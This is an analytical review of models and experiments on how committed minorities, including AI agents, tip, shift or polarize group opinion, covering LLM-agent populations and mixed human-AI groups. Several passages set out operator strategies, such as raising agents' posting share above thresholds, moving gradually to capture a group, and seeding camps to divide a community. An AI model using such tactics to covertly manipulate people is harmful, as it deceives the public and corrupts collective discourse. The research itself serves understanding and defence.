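Let a share c of the group consist of agents that always hold the new view, while everyone else adopts the majority of three opinions drawn at random. Call the share of the whole group that holds the new view y. At least two of three draws favour it with probability 3y² − 2y³, so a settled group must satisfy

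y = c + (1−c)(3y² − 2y³).

One solution is y = 1, where everyone holds the new view. The others satisfy 2y² − y + c/(1−c) = 0, which gives

y = [1 ± √(1 − 8c/(1−c))] / 4.

The lower solution is the state in which the old view survives. The upper one is a threshold. A new view that starts above it takes over, while one that starts below it falls back to the lower solution. As c grows, the two solutions approach each other, and they meet at y = 1/4 when 8c = 1−c, or c = 1/9. For larger c, the square root has no real value, and the only settled state left is the one in which the agents' view has taken over.

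| Agents' share c | Where the new view settles if everyone else starts with the old one | Starting share above which it takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 44% |
| 10% | 17% | 33% |
| 11% | 22% | 28% |
| 12% | 100% | no minimum |

When agents make up 12% of the group, the new view reaches a majority after 25 rounds and nearly everyone after 31. The agents could leave one round after the view reaches a majority, because by then most of the other members would hold it and would keep pulling the group towards it. People who are anchored to their original views would drift back to them once the agents left.

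Cruciani and colleagues prove the one-ninth result for networks in which everyone has many neighbours. Their model has no permanent agents in the group. Instead, an outsider converts each person with a fixed probability every round, which leads to the same equation. Below the critical value, the number of rounds the old majority lasts grows faster than any fixed power of the group's size, while above it the majority falls within a fixed number of rounds. The critical value rises when people consult more opinions. Solving the equation gives about 17% for samples of five and 20% for samples of seven, and the value approaches one half for very large samples.

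The calculation assumes that nobody is firmly committed to the old view. If a share b never gives it up, the equation becomes y = c + (1−b−c)(3y² − 2y³). With b at 10%, the critical mass rises only to about 13.5%, and just above that, about 86% of the group ends up holding the new view. Under plain averaging, with the same shares of agents and firm opponents, everyone else would settle 57% of the way to the agents' view. Once b exceeds one-sixth, the jump disappears and the group has no critical mass under this rule, although adding agents still spreads the new view. With b at 20%, for example, the new view reaches 13%, 26% and 50% of the group when agents make up 10%, 15% and 20% of it.

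Small changes to the rule can matter as much. *Consensus versus persistence of disagreement in opinion formation* (Colaiori and Castellano, 2018) presents a model in which people can also be undecided, and the result depends on what happens when two people with opposite views meet. If these meetings win people over to the agents' view on balance, any number of agents converts everyone. If they mostly leave people undecided, the change at the threshold is abrupt. If they strongly favour the rival view, its support shrinks smoothly to zero as the agents' share grows.

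### The naming game

The best-known estimate of a critical mass, 10%, comes from the naming game, a model of how a group settles on a word for something. Each person keeps a list of the words they know for an object, and the game repeats these steps:

1. Two people meet at random, one as speaker and one as listener.
2. The speaker says a word from their list, chosen at random.
3. If the listener already knows the word, both delete every other word from their lists.
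4. If not, the listener adds it.

If Ana knows only the old word and hears an agent use a new one, she then knows both. She keeps only the word the next speaker uses. To switch, she therefore usually needs to hear the new word twice in a row, which is very unlikely while agents are rare. Like the majority of three, this rule works against a small minority.

Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, added agents that always use the new word. They found that the critical share of these agents was about 10% when anyone could meet anyone. The time until the whole group switches grows exponentially with the group's size below that share, but only logarithmically above it. In practice, a large group below the threshold therefore keeps the old word, but a small one may switch by chance.

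*Minority Rules* (2011), a Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute press release about this work, applied the 10% figure to the spread of ideas in general. In it, Boleslaw Szymanski, one of the researchers, compared the process to the uprisings then under way in Tunisia and Egypt. But the figure comes from a naming game, a model of how people come to agree on a word, and it varies with the model's assumptions. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives a range of 10% to 40% for naming games in which people differ in how committed they are. Zhang, Lim and Szymanski (2013), in *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks*, found that the threshold shifts when people have few contacts. According to *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015), a smaller minority is enough when the rest of the group is divided among many words.

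### Twenty people and a face without a name

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on 194 people in ten groups of about 20. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants met in random pairs online, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had agreed on a name, confederates of the experimenters joined the game and always used a different one. The confederates made up 15% to 35% of the players, depending on the group.

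Very few participants switched in groups with less than 25% confederates, while 72% took up the new name in groups with 25% or more. The naming game had predicted this threshold. According to Ye and Zino, the model gives a critical mass of about 25% when it is set to the experiment's group size and number of rounds. The same model gives 10% for very large groups, so the two figures don't conflict.

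The experiment is good evidence that a threshold exists, but it can't show precisely where it is. In a group of 20, adding one confederate raises the confederates' share of the group by about five percentage points, and with ten groups in total, each share was tested only a few times.

In a later experiment that Ye and Zino describe, groups of 12, including two to four bots, tried to agree on one of two options. The bots first supported one option and then all switched to the other. Some groups followed quickly, some after a delay and some not at all. Participants tended to match the others, but they also tended to keep their current choice and to move towards whichever option had just gained supporters. A model without either of the last two tendencies couldn't reproduce the range of outcomes. Agents might therefore have more influence by joining one after another than all at once, although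 the experiment didn't test this.

### Whether a name can stand in for a belief

In the naming experiment, no name was more correct than another, and participants earned money only by agreeing. Even someone who liked the old name should have switched once their next partner was more likely than not to use the new one. A person who thinks a vaccine is unsafe has no comparable reason to change their mind when others do. They may have their own evidence or experience, and being wrong could harm them more than being in the minority.

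A threshold can exist even when the stakes are high. Ye and Zino discuss footbinding in China, which parents continued because unbound feet harmed a daughter's marriage prospects. The practice survived official attempts to end it from 1665 onwards, then disappeared within about 30 years in the early twentieth century. It resembled a naming convention in that each family's best choice depended on what other families did.

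Some political behaviour has this feature too. Voters may abandon a candidate they think can't win, as players did in Stewart and colleagues' voting game, and people may avoid saying things that would isolate them. Centola and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to what people say and do together than to what they privately believe.

### Groups made only of AI agents

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language models in place of people. Most groups had 24 agents. In each meeting, two agents chose between the letters Q and M, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Agents had a record of their last few meetings but weren't told they belonged to a group. Ashery and colleagues started each group in full agreement on one letter, then added agents that always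 chose the other.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn the agreement ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67% for Llama 2 70B. Groups built on Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the weaker of the two letters without any committed agents.

Individual agents had no significant preference between the two letters on their first choice, but one appeared once they had a history to interpret. Llama 3.1 agents that had failed to match twice, using M and then Q, chose M next 85% of the time. Those that had used Q and then M chose Q next only 45% of the time. Over many meetings, such differences make one convention easy to overturn and the other hard. The one-ninth calculation assumes no such preference, so its threshold is the same in both directions.

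*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found the same asymmetry with four other models and with words for emotions, colours and shapes as well as letters. For one pair of emotion words, 3% of the agents could shift a group one way, but shifting it back took more than 63%. Some changes happened spontaneously, others were impossible with any number of committed agents, and a few pairs left the group permanently unsettled. As groups grew, the threshold rose or fell depending on the model and the words, then levelled off in large groups. A test on 24 agents may therefore give the wrong threshold for 10,000.

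These agents had a reason to match. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, removed it. They showed an agent a list of what every other agent supported, such as "cats" or "dogs", and asked which opinion it wanted to support. They repeated this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political. If m is the lead of the first opinion (the share that supports it minus the share that supports the second), an agent chose the first opinion with probability

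P = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

This is the formula physicists use for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field. The number β measures conformity. At β = 2 and with no bias, an agent that sees 75% support for an opinion joins it 88% of the time. The number h is the model's bias. At h = 0.1, an agent is undecided when the second opinion leads 55% to 45%.

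An established opinion can resist the model's bias only if β is greater than 1 and the bias is small enough. The critical mass then follows from the two numbers. De Marzo and colleagues express it as stubborn agents per ordinary agent. The table converts it to a share of the whole group, for illustrative values:

| Conformity β | Bias towards the stubborn agents' opinion | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
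| 1.5 | 0 | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 16% |
| 3 | 0 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 2 | −0.1 | 22% |

Stronger conformity protects the established opinion, because agents follow the majority more reliably, but it also protects any opinion that replaces it. In one test, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones built on Gemma 3 27B and argued for classifying people by biological sex instead of gender self-identification, the opinion the model favoured. The group adopted the stubborn agents' view and kept it after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect, because the model's bias was too strong.

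The predicted thresholds matched the measured ones well across the nine models. But the agents saw only a list of labels, without arguments or a record of their own earlier choice, so the thresholds measure how models react to a headcount rather than to a discussion.

### A smooth rise with no threshold

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports a gradual shift rather than a tipping point. Groups of 20 agents discussed whether an invented town should expand its railway or keep its roads. As the researchers raised the share of committed agents from 5% to 40%, the average opinion of the others rose smoothly with all four models.

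The experiment's design explains this. Language models wrote and interpreted the messages, but a fixed formula updated each agent's belief, a number between 0 and 1. Leaving anchors aside, this formula is a form of averaging. If each agent moves a tenth of the way to the average opinion it hears each round, a committed share of 10% closes 18% of the gap in 20 rounds, 20% closes 33%, and 40% closes 56%. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* proves that such a formula can't produce a tipping point.

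The smooth rise is therefore not evidence that language models lack thresholds when they decide for themselves, though it does show that putting a discussion into words doesn't create one. Ashery and De Marzo's agents had to pick one of two options, while the agents here could become slightly more favourable to railways. People can do both. They may grow gradually more doubtful about a policy over months and then switch their vote in a day.

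### What a percentage can tell a mixed group

None of these figures comes from a discussion between people and language-model agents. Applying them to one requires measuring the agents' share of the opinions people see, which is c in the equations, not their share of the accounts. Suppose 20 of a forum's 1,000 accounts, or 2%, are AI agents. If each posts seven times as often as a person, the agents write 12.5% of the posts, which is above the one-ninth threshold for readers who follow the majority of three random posts.

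The threshold also depends on movement and time. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates people who follow the majority of their neighbours. Committed agents needed to make up about 25% of the population if they stayed in place, but roughly a tenth of that if they sometimes swapped places with a neighbour. The threshold fell further in longer runs and rose when people had longer memories. An AI agent can move between online communities much more easily than a person can, so a threshold measured in a fixed group may be too high for a platform.

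But when many people are firmly committed to their view, as on a contested political question, the majority-of-three rule has no threshold. Agents can still shift opinion gradually when their share of the group is below a quoted percentage, and exceeding that percentage won't necessarily change the group's view.

Measuring how people in the particular group respond to different levels of visible support would be more useful than the percentage. The group can have a critical mass if much less than a quarter of readers adopt a view that a quarter of posts support, and much more than three-quarters adopt a view that three-quarters of posts support. If readers respond in proportion to the support they see, the group has no critical mass, and the number of agents affects only how far and how fast opinion moves.

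## Polarized groups and groups that never settle

All the agents considered so far promote a single view. An operator may instead want a group not to agree, for example to keep a town from approving a plan. A group can lack agreement in four ways:

| State | Example, on a scale from 0 to 100 | After 50 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable disagreement | Ana starts at 40 and Ben at 60. Each averages the other's current opinion with their own starting one. | 47 and 53 | 47 and 53 |
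| Two distant camps | Four people start at 10, 20, 80 and 90. Each averages all opinions within 30 points of their own. | 15, 15, 85, 85 | 15, 15, 85, 85 |
| Endless fluctuation | Every round, Ana and Ben each toss a coin and copy either an agent fixed at 0 or one fixed at 100. | each at 0 or 100 | each at 0 or 100 |
| Slow convergence | Ana starts at 0 and Ben at 100. Each closes 1% of the gap per round. | 32 and 68 | 50 and 50 |

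Opinions have stopped changing in both stable disagreement and distant camps, but the variance is 11 in the stable disagreement example and 1,225 in the distant camps example. Someone who surveys a group only once can easily mistake one state for another. At round 50, the slowly converging pair is much farther apart than the pair in stable disagreement, although it is the only one of the two that will ever agree. The fluctuating pair agrees completely about half the time, by chance.

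### Persistent agents on both sides

In the voter model, people copy the opinion of a random contact. An agent that never changes its opinion eventually wins over any finite connected group if no such agent opposes it. If one does, neither can win the group over permanently. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) analyzes the case where Z agents always say yes, Z always say no, and everyone else copies.

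Copying alone favours neither side, because a yes is as likely to replace a no as the reverse. The agents pull the group towards an even split, since others copy them but they never copy anyone. In a group of N people, they move it 2Z/N of the way to an even split each round. Chance pushes the group away again, adding a variance of about 1/(2N) per round. Both effects are a tenth as strong in a group ten times as large, so they balance at the same point.

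In a large group, the long-run distribution of the share x that says yes therefore depends only on Z. The probability of a share near x is proportional to [x(1−x)]^(Z−1), which is the Beta(Z, Z) distribution. Its mean is one half and its variance is 1/(4(2Z+1)), so for Z = 10 the standard deviation is about 0.11.

| Agents on each side | Standard deviation of the yes share | Time during which one view has more than 60% |
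|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.04 | less than 1% |

With one agent on each side, every split is equally likely. With ten on each side, the group usually stays near an even split, whether it has a thousand members or a million. If the sides are unequal, the average split matches the ratio of agents, so 20 agents for yes and 10 for no give an average yes share of two-thirds.

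The result that 20 accounts could keep a million people divided depends on unlimited time. By the same equations, a group of 1,000 with ten agents on each side covers half the distance back to an even split in about 35 rounds. A group of a million needs about 35,000 rounds, or 95 years at one round a day. If people copy only one in a hundred of the opinions they see, the process takes a hundred times longer. Even without agents, a large group would take very long to agree by random copying, because the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to the group's size, so the agents would be preventing an agreement that was not going to happen soon anyway.

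The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet anyone, including the agents. Mobilia and colleagues found that the width of the distribution doesn't depend on the group's size even when people copy only their neighbours on a ring or a square grid, with the agents scattered at random. But an operator's 20 accounts aren't scattered at random if they are all in one part of a platform.

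The result is least relevant to politics because it assumes that nobody else is persistent. Suppose that in a population of a million, 1% (10,000 people) are firmly committed to yes and another 1% to no. The yes share then hardly moves from one half. Adding ten agents to each side makes no noticeable difference, and adding ten to the yes side alone raises the average yes share only from 50% to 50.02%.

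People who follow majorities are also harder to keep divided than people who copy. If everyone else adopts the majority view among three random opinions, the agents on each side must make up more than a sixth of the whole group to keep it evenly split. With 10% on each side, one view ends up with about 85% of the group. The agents' effect under this rule depends on their share of the group, so 20 accounts in a million could not keep it divided.

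The model by Mobilia and colleagues is worth taking seriously mainly because it allows individuals to keep switching opinions while the totals barely move. Starnini and colleagues describe this pattern in European surveys, where the distribution of opinion is very stable from year to year although panel studies show that individuals often change their answers. Mobilia and colleagues also show that their model can produce swings resembling those in American presidential elections from 1876 to 2004, but this is weaker evidence because many other models could produce them too.

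### Averaging without settling

Opinions can also fluctuate forever among people who average their views with those of others, as in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, where people meet one other person at a time and some agents hold fixed, opposing views.

Opinions fluctuate more when the influence weight is larger. Suppose that each round Eli meets either an agent fixed at 100 or a neighbour fixed at 0, with equal probability. His opinion averages 50 in the long run. If he adopts the whole opinion of whomever he meets, as in the voter model, he is always 50 points away from that average. With a weight of 0.2, which is about right for a long argument with an AI agent, he is typically 17 points away. With a weight of 0.01, as for a single post, he is typically only 3.5 points away, so a person who skims posts from both sides appears to disagree steadily with both.

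For his opinion to keep fluctuating, Eli must also meet people one at a time. If he averaged both opinions every round, his own would move to 50 and stay there. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that people with the same long-run average opinion can still disagree at any given moment, because their opinions can fluctuate almost independently.

Outside signals, such as news reports, can also keep opinions from settling, even without opposed agents. Fraiman, Lin and Olvera-Cravioto (2024) add such signals to an averaging rule in *Opinion dynamics on directed complex networks*. If the signals vary at random and keep some weight, opinions approach a fixed distribution but keep changing within it. Members of a forum may therefore keep changing their minds because they are following the news.

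### People who ignore distant opinions

Bounded confidence can produce lasting camps without any persistent agent. In the version by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, every person does the following in each round:

1. They look at the opinions of the people they are linked to.
2. They discard any that differ from their own by more than a set bound.
3. They adopt the average of the rest, including their own.

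In this example, five people all see one another, have a bound of 20 and start at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The table shows what happens when persistent agents at 90 join them.

| | No agent | One agent at 90 | Three agents at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 | 40, 45, 50, 55, 67.5 | 40, 45, 50, 55, 75 |
| In the end | all at 50 | all at 51 | four at 49, one at 90 |

At first, only the person at 70 listens to the agents. If there is one agent, the other people pull that person back to 67.5, which is out of the agent's range, and then everyone ignores the agent. Three agents win the person over, but this splits the group. The other four people end up slightly farther from the agents than they would have otherwise, because they have lost contact with the member whose view was closest to the agents'.

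An agent that moves gradually can shift the group much further. Suppose one agent lets the five people agree on 50, then argues for 60, and later for 70, 80 and 90, each time waiting until the group has nearly caught up. Nobody has a reason to ignore it, and all five end up at 90. The agent isn't strictly persistent, because its opinion changes, but it changes on its operator's schedule and not in response to anyone else.

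In 2015, Hegselmann and Krause studied fixed agents as "constant signals", which Starnini and colleagues say can represent charismatic leaders or the media. *Static and Dynamic Strategies for Influencing Opinions in Social Networks* (Tarantino, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and moving agents in simulated networks of 1,000 people. People's opinions started anywhere between 0 and 1, and each person had a bound between 0.05 and 0.25. The agents made up 0.1% to 2% of the network. Fixed agents stayed at 1, while moving agents started at 0.5 and rose to 1 in steps of 0.1.

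Fixed agents raised the average opinion from about 0.5 to between 0.55 and 0.7, depending on their number and position. They quickly attracted about 30% of the population, mostly people who already leaned their way, and left those at the other end almost unchanged. Increasing the agents from 1% to 2% of the network had little additional effect. When the agents changed their opinions gradually, even one among 1,000 brought the opinions of at least 85% of the population close to 1.

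Adding more agents sometimes made the gradual strategy less effective. When many agents held well-connected positions, they drew a large part of the network toward 0.5 so quickly that this group could no longer influence people whose opinions were farther from 0.5. Agents placed at random drew people in more slowly but ended up drawing in more of them.

The capture argument explains why the single moving agent succeeds, since moving gradually keeps the group connected to the agent. The simulation has no anchors or opposing persistent agents, and it allows up to 10,000 rounds. The bound also limits how fast the agent can go, because people can move at most the influence weight times the bound in each round. With a weight of 0.01 and a bound of 20 points, the limit is 0.2 points per round, so shifting the group by 20 points takes at least 100 rounds.

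Anchors would limit the agent's influence much more. If everyone has an anchor weight of 0.05, a group that gives the agent a weight of 0.01 stops moving about 4 points from its original position, with the agent 20 points ahead of it. If the agent gets any further ahead, people ignore it.

Tarantino and colleagues note that agents with changing opinions cost far more to program and manage than static bots. Language models probably reduce this difference, because an operator can change an agent's opinion by editing its instructions.

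The evidence that people have such a bound is mixed. Starnini and colleagues describe an experiment in which whether people kept their opinion, compromised or copied someone else's depended on differences in confidence, not on the distance between opinions. In another experiment, on the redistribution of wealth, people were more likely to converge with a peer they felt close to. In the British persuasion trial, the people who disagreed with the AI model moved more than average.

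A bound may instead determine whom people are willing to read. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* reports field experiments on this. In one, the researchers randomly assigned users to be followed by a bot that shared their politics, had opposing politics or was neutral. They concluded that blocking accounts from the other side helps sort the network by party. An extreme agent could then persuade its readers and still recruit few people, because most of those who disagree have blocked it.

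### People who move away

Under bounded confidence, a distant opinion has no effect. Other models, such as the one in *When Pull Turns to Shove* (2020), assume that people move towards opinions near their own and away from distant ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, two people at 30 and 70 who repel each other would drift to opposite ends, whereas under bounded confidence they would stay where they are. An operator could exploit this repulsion by having an agent argue offensively for the view the operator wants people to reject.

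The best-known evidence for repulsion is a field experiment with bots, reported in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018). Bail, Argyle and colleagues surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a randomly selected group of these users $11 to follow a bot for a month, without telling them what it would post. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from the other side's politicians, opinion leaders, media organizations and nonprofit groups.

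Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.21. Democrats became more liberal by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. For Republicans who correctly answered every question about the bot's tweets, the estimate rises to 0.60 points. That estimate comes from attributing the overall difference to the 53 of 316 recipients who answered everything correctly, so it isn't separate evidence that reading more tweets pushes people further away.

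Bail and colleagues couldn't identify what caused the shift. They say participants may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or to elites, who are more polarized than ordinary voters. The bots also didn't argue with anyone, so exposure to them differs from exposure to an AI agent that answers a person's objections. In the election trials, likely Trump voters moved towards Harris when the model argued for her.

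Laboratory experiments have tested whether people move away from an opinion just because it is far from their own. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, showed 89 students in the Netherlands the opinion of one anonymous person at a time, then asked the students for their own opinion again. The farther away the other opinion was, the more the students moved towards it. By the study's estimates, a student 50 points away moved about 10 points, and one 80 points away moved about 17.

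In a second experiment, with 100 students, Takács and colleagues tried to make participants dislike the other person, for example by showing that the person had failed to cooperate with them in a game. Participants moved away in 8.7% of these cases, compared with 7.4% without the manipulation, a difference that chance could easily explain. But they still rated the other person 57 out of 100 on average, slightly on the liking side, compared with 60 without the manipulation, so the experiment is a weak test of what happens when people really dislike someone.

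The two studies don't contradict each other, because Takács and colleagues avoided any mention of groups, whereas the Twitter bots shared messages from the opposing party's leaders for a month. People may be repelled by a rival group but not by a distant opinion. A later online experiment fits this explanation. *Polarization on social media* (Keijzer, Mäs and Flache, 2024) found weak evidence of repulsion, and only where disagreement was very large. According to Starnini and colleagues, repulsion required both strong disagreement and an ideological difference.

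Other studies since 2018 have mostly failed to find repulsion, though none of the following repeated the Twitter design:

- Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, gave people information that contradicted their views in three large survey experiments. Opinions moved in the direction of the information. A later list of errata corrects eight errors in the published article and leaves this finding unchanged.
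- In a 2021 experiment by Levy, people who subscribed to opposing news outlets on Facebook came to dislike the other party less, as *Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* (2021) reports. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* sets this result against the Twitter experiment and points out that the posts came from news outlets.
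- *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment with 23,377 users during the 2020 American election. Cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third exposed people to more from the other side, but had no measurable effect on any of eight measures of their attitudes.

*Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* describes a survey experiment in which opposing views from experts drove people further apart on the issue, while opposing views from celebrities did not. An agent that poses as an expert could therefore alienate the people it is meant to persuade.

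Repulsion drives two camps apart only if it is frequent or strong enough to outweigh attraction. Suppose a meeting between members of opposite camps either closes 10% of the gap between them or widens it by 2%. The gap grows on average only if more than 83% of meetings end in repulsion. If attraction and repulsion are equally strong, the threshold is 50%. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which showing people more opposing views reduces division where attraction dominates and deepens it where repulsion does. When Keijzer and colleagues ran a simulation using the responses they had measured, showing people more varied opinions reduced polarization.

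Camps can also form without repulsion if people talk mostly to those who agree with them. Starnini and colleagues describe an experiment in which an exchange of arguments could explain polarization without repulsion, because people tended to pick up arguments for the side they already favoured. In another experiment, British participants discussed immigration policy over Zoom. Those in like-minded groups became more extreme and more hostile to the other side, while those in mixed groups became less hostile. An operator may therefore divide a community more effectively with agents that join each camp and supply it with new arguments than with agents that confront the camps.

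## Experiments in which people and AI agents form a shared view

Only a few experiments have studied mixed groups, in which several people and several AI agents can influence one another, and even fewer have measured the people's beliefs.

The number of groups matters more in these experiments than the number of people. Members of a group influence one another, so 24 people who have played together for an hour provide only one observation of how such a group behaves. With one group per condition, researchers can't separate the effect of the agents from the effect of chance, such as who happened to say what first.

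### Agreeing on a description

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, varied the share of agents in groups of 24. The human players came from Chinese universities. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that can read images. Players knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many agents there were. They repeated these steps for 40 rounds:

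1. The game paired the players at random.
2. Both partners saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces, and each wrote one sentence describing it.
3. They saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. A higher score earned them more money.

The tangram stayed the same, so a group could gradually settle on one description. Chen and colleagues measured agreement as the average similarity between all pairs of sentences in the last round, on a scale where 1 means identical.

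| AI agents among the 24 players | Agreement in the last round | Compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.75 | +8% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.53 | −23% |
| 12 (50%) | 0.59 | −15% |
| 18 (75%) | 0.73 | +4% |

The groups with three and 18 agents agreed about equally well, but on very different descriptions. The group with three agents likened the figure to something familiar, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 listed shapes, with words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Descriptions were scored from 0 to 1 on how far they compared the figure to a real thing, and the average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18.

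In the groups with eight or more agents, people moved further towards the agents' original wording than the agents moved towards the people's. The agents also introduced more than their share of the words these groups settled on. In groups with eight agents, the agents scored 61% on a measure that corrects for their number, where 50% would be exactly their share. This roughly means that each agent used these words one and a half times as often as each person did in the rounds after the words first appeared.

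### Why the middle shares agreed least

Some of the dip and recovery could come from how the measure counts pairs. If people and agents ignored each other completely, and two sentences had a similarity of 0.9 when they came from the same camp and 0.3 when they came from different camps, agreement would be 0.90 with no agents, 0.76 with three, 0.62 with eight, 0.59 with 12 and 0.67 with 18. It would fall and recover without anyone influencing anyone, because pairs from different camps are most common when the camps are about equal in size. With 18 agents, more than half of all pairs consist of two agents, whose sentences were already similar before the first exchange.

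The high agreement in that group is therefore weak evidence that the people joined in. Better evidence is that the six people moved a long way towards the agents' wording. Counting pairs also can't explain why agreement rose with three agents, or why it was lower with eight than with 12.

Chance might explain both results, because Chen and colleagues ran only one group at each share. Their statistical tests compare individual players, so the tests would give very small p-values even if the groups differed only by chance. Nobody knows how much all-human groups differ from one another in this game, and an 8% rise could easily fall within the normal range. The dip is more credible, because agreement was about as low or lower in two other groups with eight agents of the same model.

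### Persistent, accommodating and weaker agents

In those two groups, the agents' instructions were changed to test the effect. Agents in one group were told to reuse their partner's phrasing, while agents in the other were told to keep their own wording and make only small adjustments. A third group used the ordinary instructions with a weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Eight agents among 24 players | Agreement in the last round | Agents' influence on ideas relative to words |
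|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Instructions to imitate partners | no significant change | 0.34 |
| Instructions to keep their own wording | 0.48 | 1.30 |
| Ordinary instructions, weaker model | 0.73 | 0.46 |

The last column divides the agents' contribution to the ideas in the final descriptions (such as a sitting animal or a set of triangles) by their contribution to the vocabulary. A ratio above 1 means agents shaped the ideas more than the words. The ratio can also rise because agents contributed less to the vocabulary, so it is an indirect measure of their influence on the ideas. Chen and colleagues conclude that more persistent agents had more influence over the content but made the group agree less.

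Plain averaging predicts both effects. Suppose that at each meeting, any partner willing to move shifts their description a tenth of the way toward the other's. If people and agents both move, only about 1% of the gap between the average person and the average agent remains by round 40, and both averages are about a third of the way from the people's starting point to the agents'. If the agents never move, the people go three-quarters of the way to the agents' view by then. The game would thus end before the group agrees, with the people much closer to the agents' view than if the agents had moved too. Forty rounds are too few to show whether persistent agents would eventually capture the group, as the capture argument predicts.

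The group with the weaker model agreed slightly better than the all-human group. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the weaker agents' inconsistent wording from round to round, which left people free to agree among themselves. If so, the share of agents needed to disrupt a group depends on the model, and one-third isn't a general threshold for mixed groups.

### Reluctance to copy an AI

After the game, each player reviewed nine of their exchanges, guessed whether the partner was a person or an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. When players thought the partner was an AI, their willingness was 0.46 points lower, after Chen and colleagues controlled for how similar the description was to the player's own and to the group's. Players were more willing to adopt descriptions similar to what the rest of the group was writing.

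The reluctance faded, and even reversed, in the group with 18 agents. People in that group also agreed less with its final description than people in the three-agent group did. This fits pressure to conform better than persuasion. But the group included only six people, and the ratings can't show whether players were reluctant because they suspected an AI or suspected an AI because they found the description awkward.

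Even real reluctance to follow AI agents protects a group only if people can tell who the agents are. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked on short tasks in groups of three, and some groups included unannounced AI teammates. Afterwards, participants labelled 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of the human ones. Anyone who discounted the teammates they suspected would have discounted people almost as often as agents. A computer could accurately tell the two apart from the way they wrote, so the cues were there, but people used them badly. Many relied on quick replies or scripted-sounding language, which didn't reliably identify AI.

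### Statements about red meat

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that deals more closely with opinion. Each position in a five-by-five grid held a statement on whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. At the start, 14 statements supported this claim and 11 opposed it. In each of eight rounds, the participant at each position saw the statements there and at the neighbouring positions, chose the one they thought the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it so that the group would accept it.

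Gaubert and colleagues had a language model code each statement as −1 (no), 0 (neutral or both) or 1 (yes), and measured polarization as the variance of these scores. Polarization began at about 0.99. After eight rounds, it was 0.45 in a network of people and 0.20 in a network of half people and half Grok 4 Fast agents. Networks made only of these agents averaged 0.36.

The mixed network became less polarized partly because the "no" side disappeared, leaving only neutral and "yes" statements by the end. The variance of such a mix can't exceed 0.25, whatever the proportions. Gaubert and colleagues suggest that the agents may have acted as bridges between opposing views, but the score would be equally low if the network had simply lost its minority view.

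They ran the human and mixed networks only once each, and call the results preliminary. They ran the AI-only condition 21 times, and the 95% confidence interval for its average was 0.22 to 0.49, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between networks. If human and mixed networks vary as much, two networks of the same kind would typically differ by chance by more than 0.25, the difference between the human network and the mixed one. Detecting a true difference of that size reliably would take about 23 networks of each kind, or almost 7,000 people, because each human network needs 200 participants and each mixed one needs 100.

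The design also doesn't measure how participants' own beliefs change. A new participant took over each position in every round, so nobody had an earlier opinion to defend. This removes anchoring, the condition that most limits a persistent agent's influence. Participants also wrote what they thought others would accept, not what they believed themselves. This wording affects the results, at least for agents. When Gaubert and colleagues asked all-AI networks for the agents' own opinions instead, final polarization averaged 0.57 rather than 0.36.

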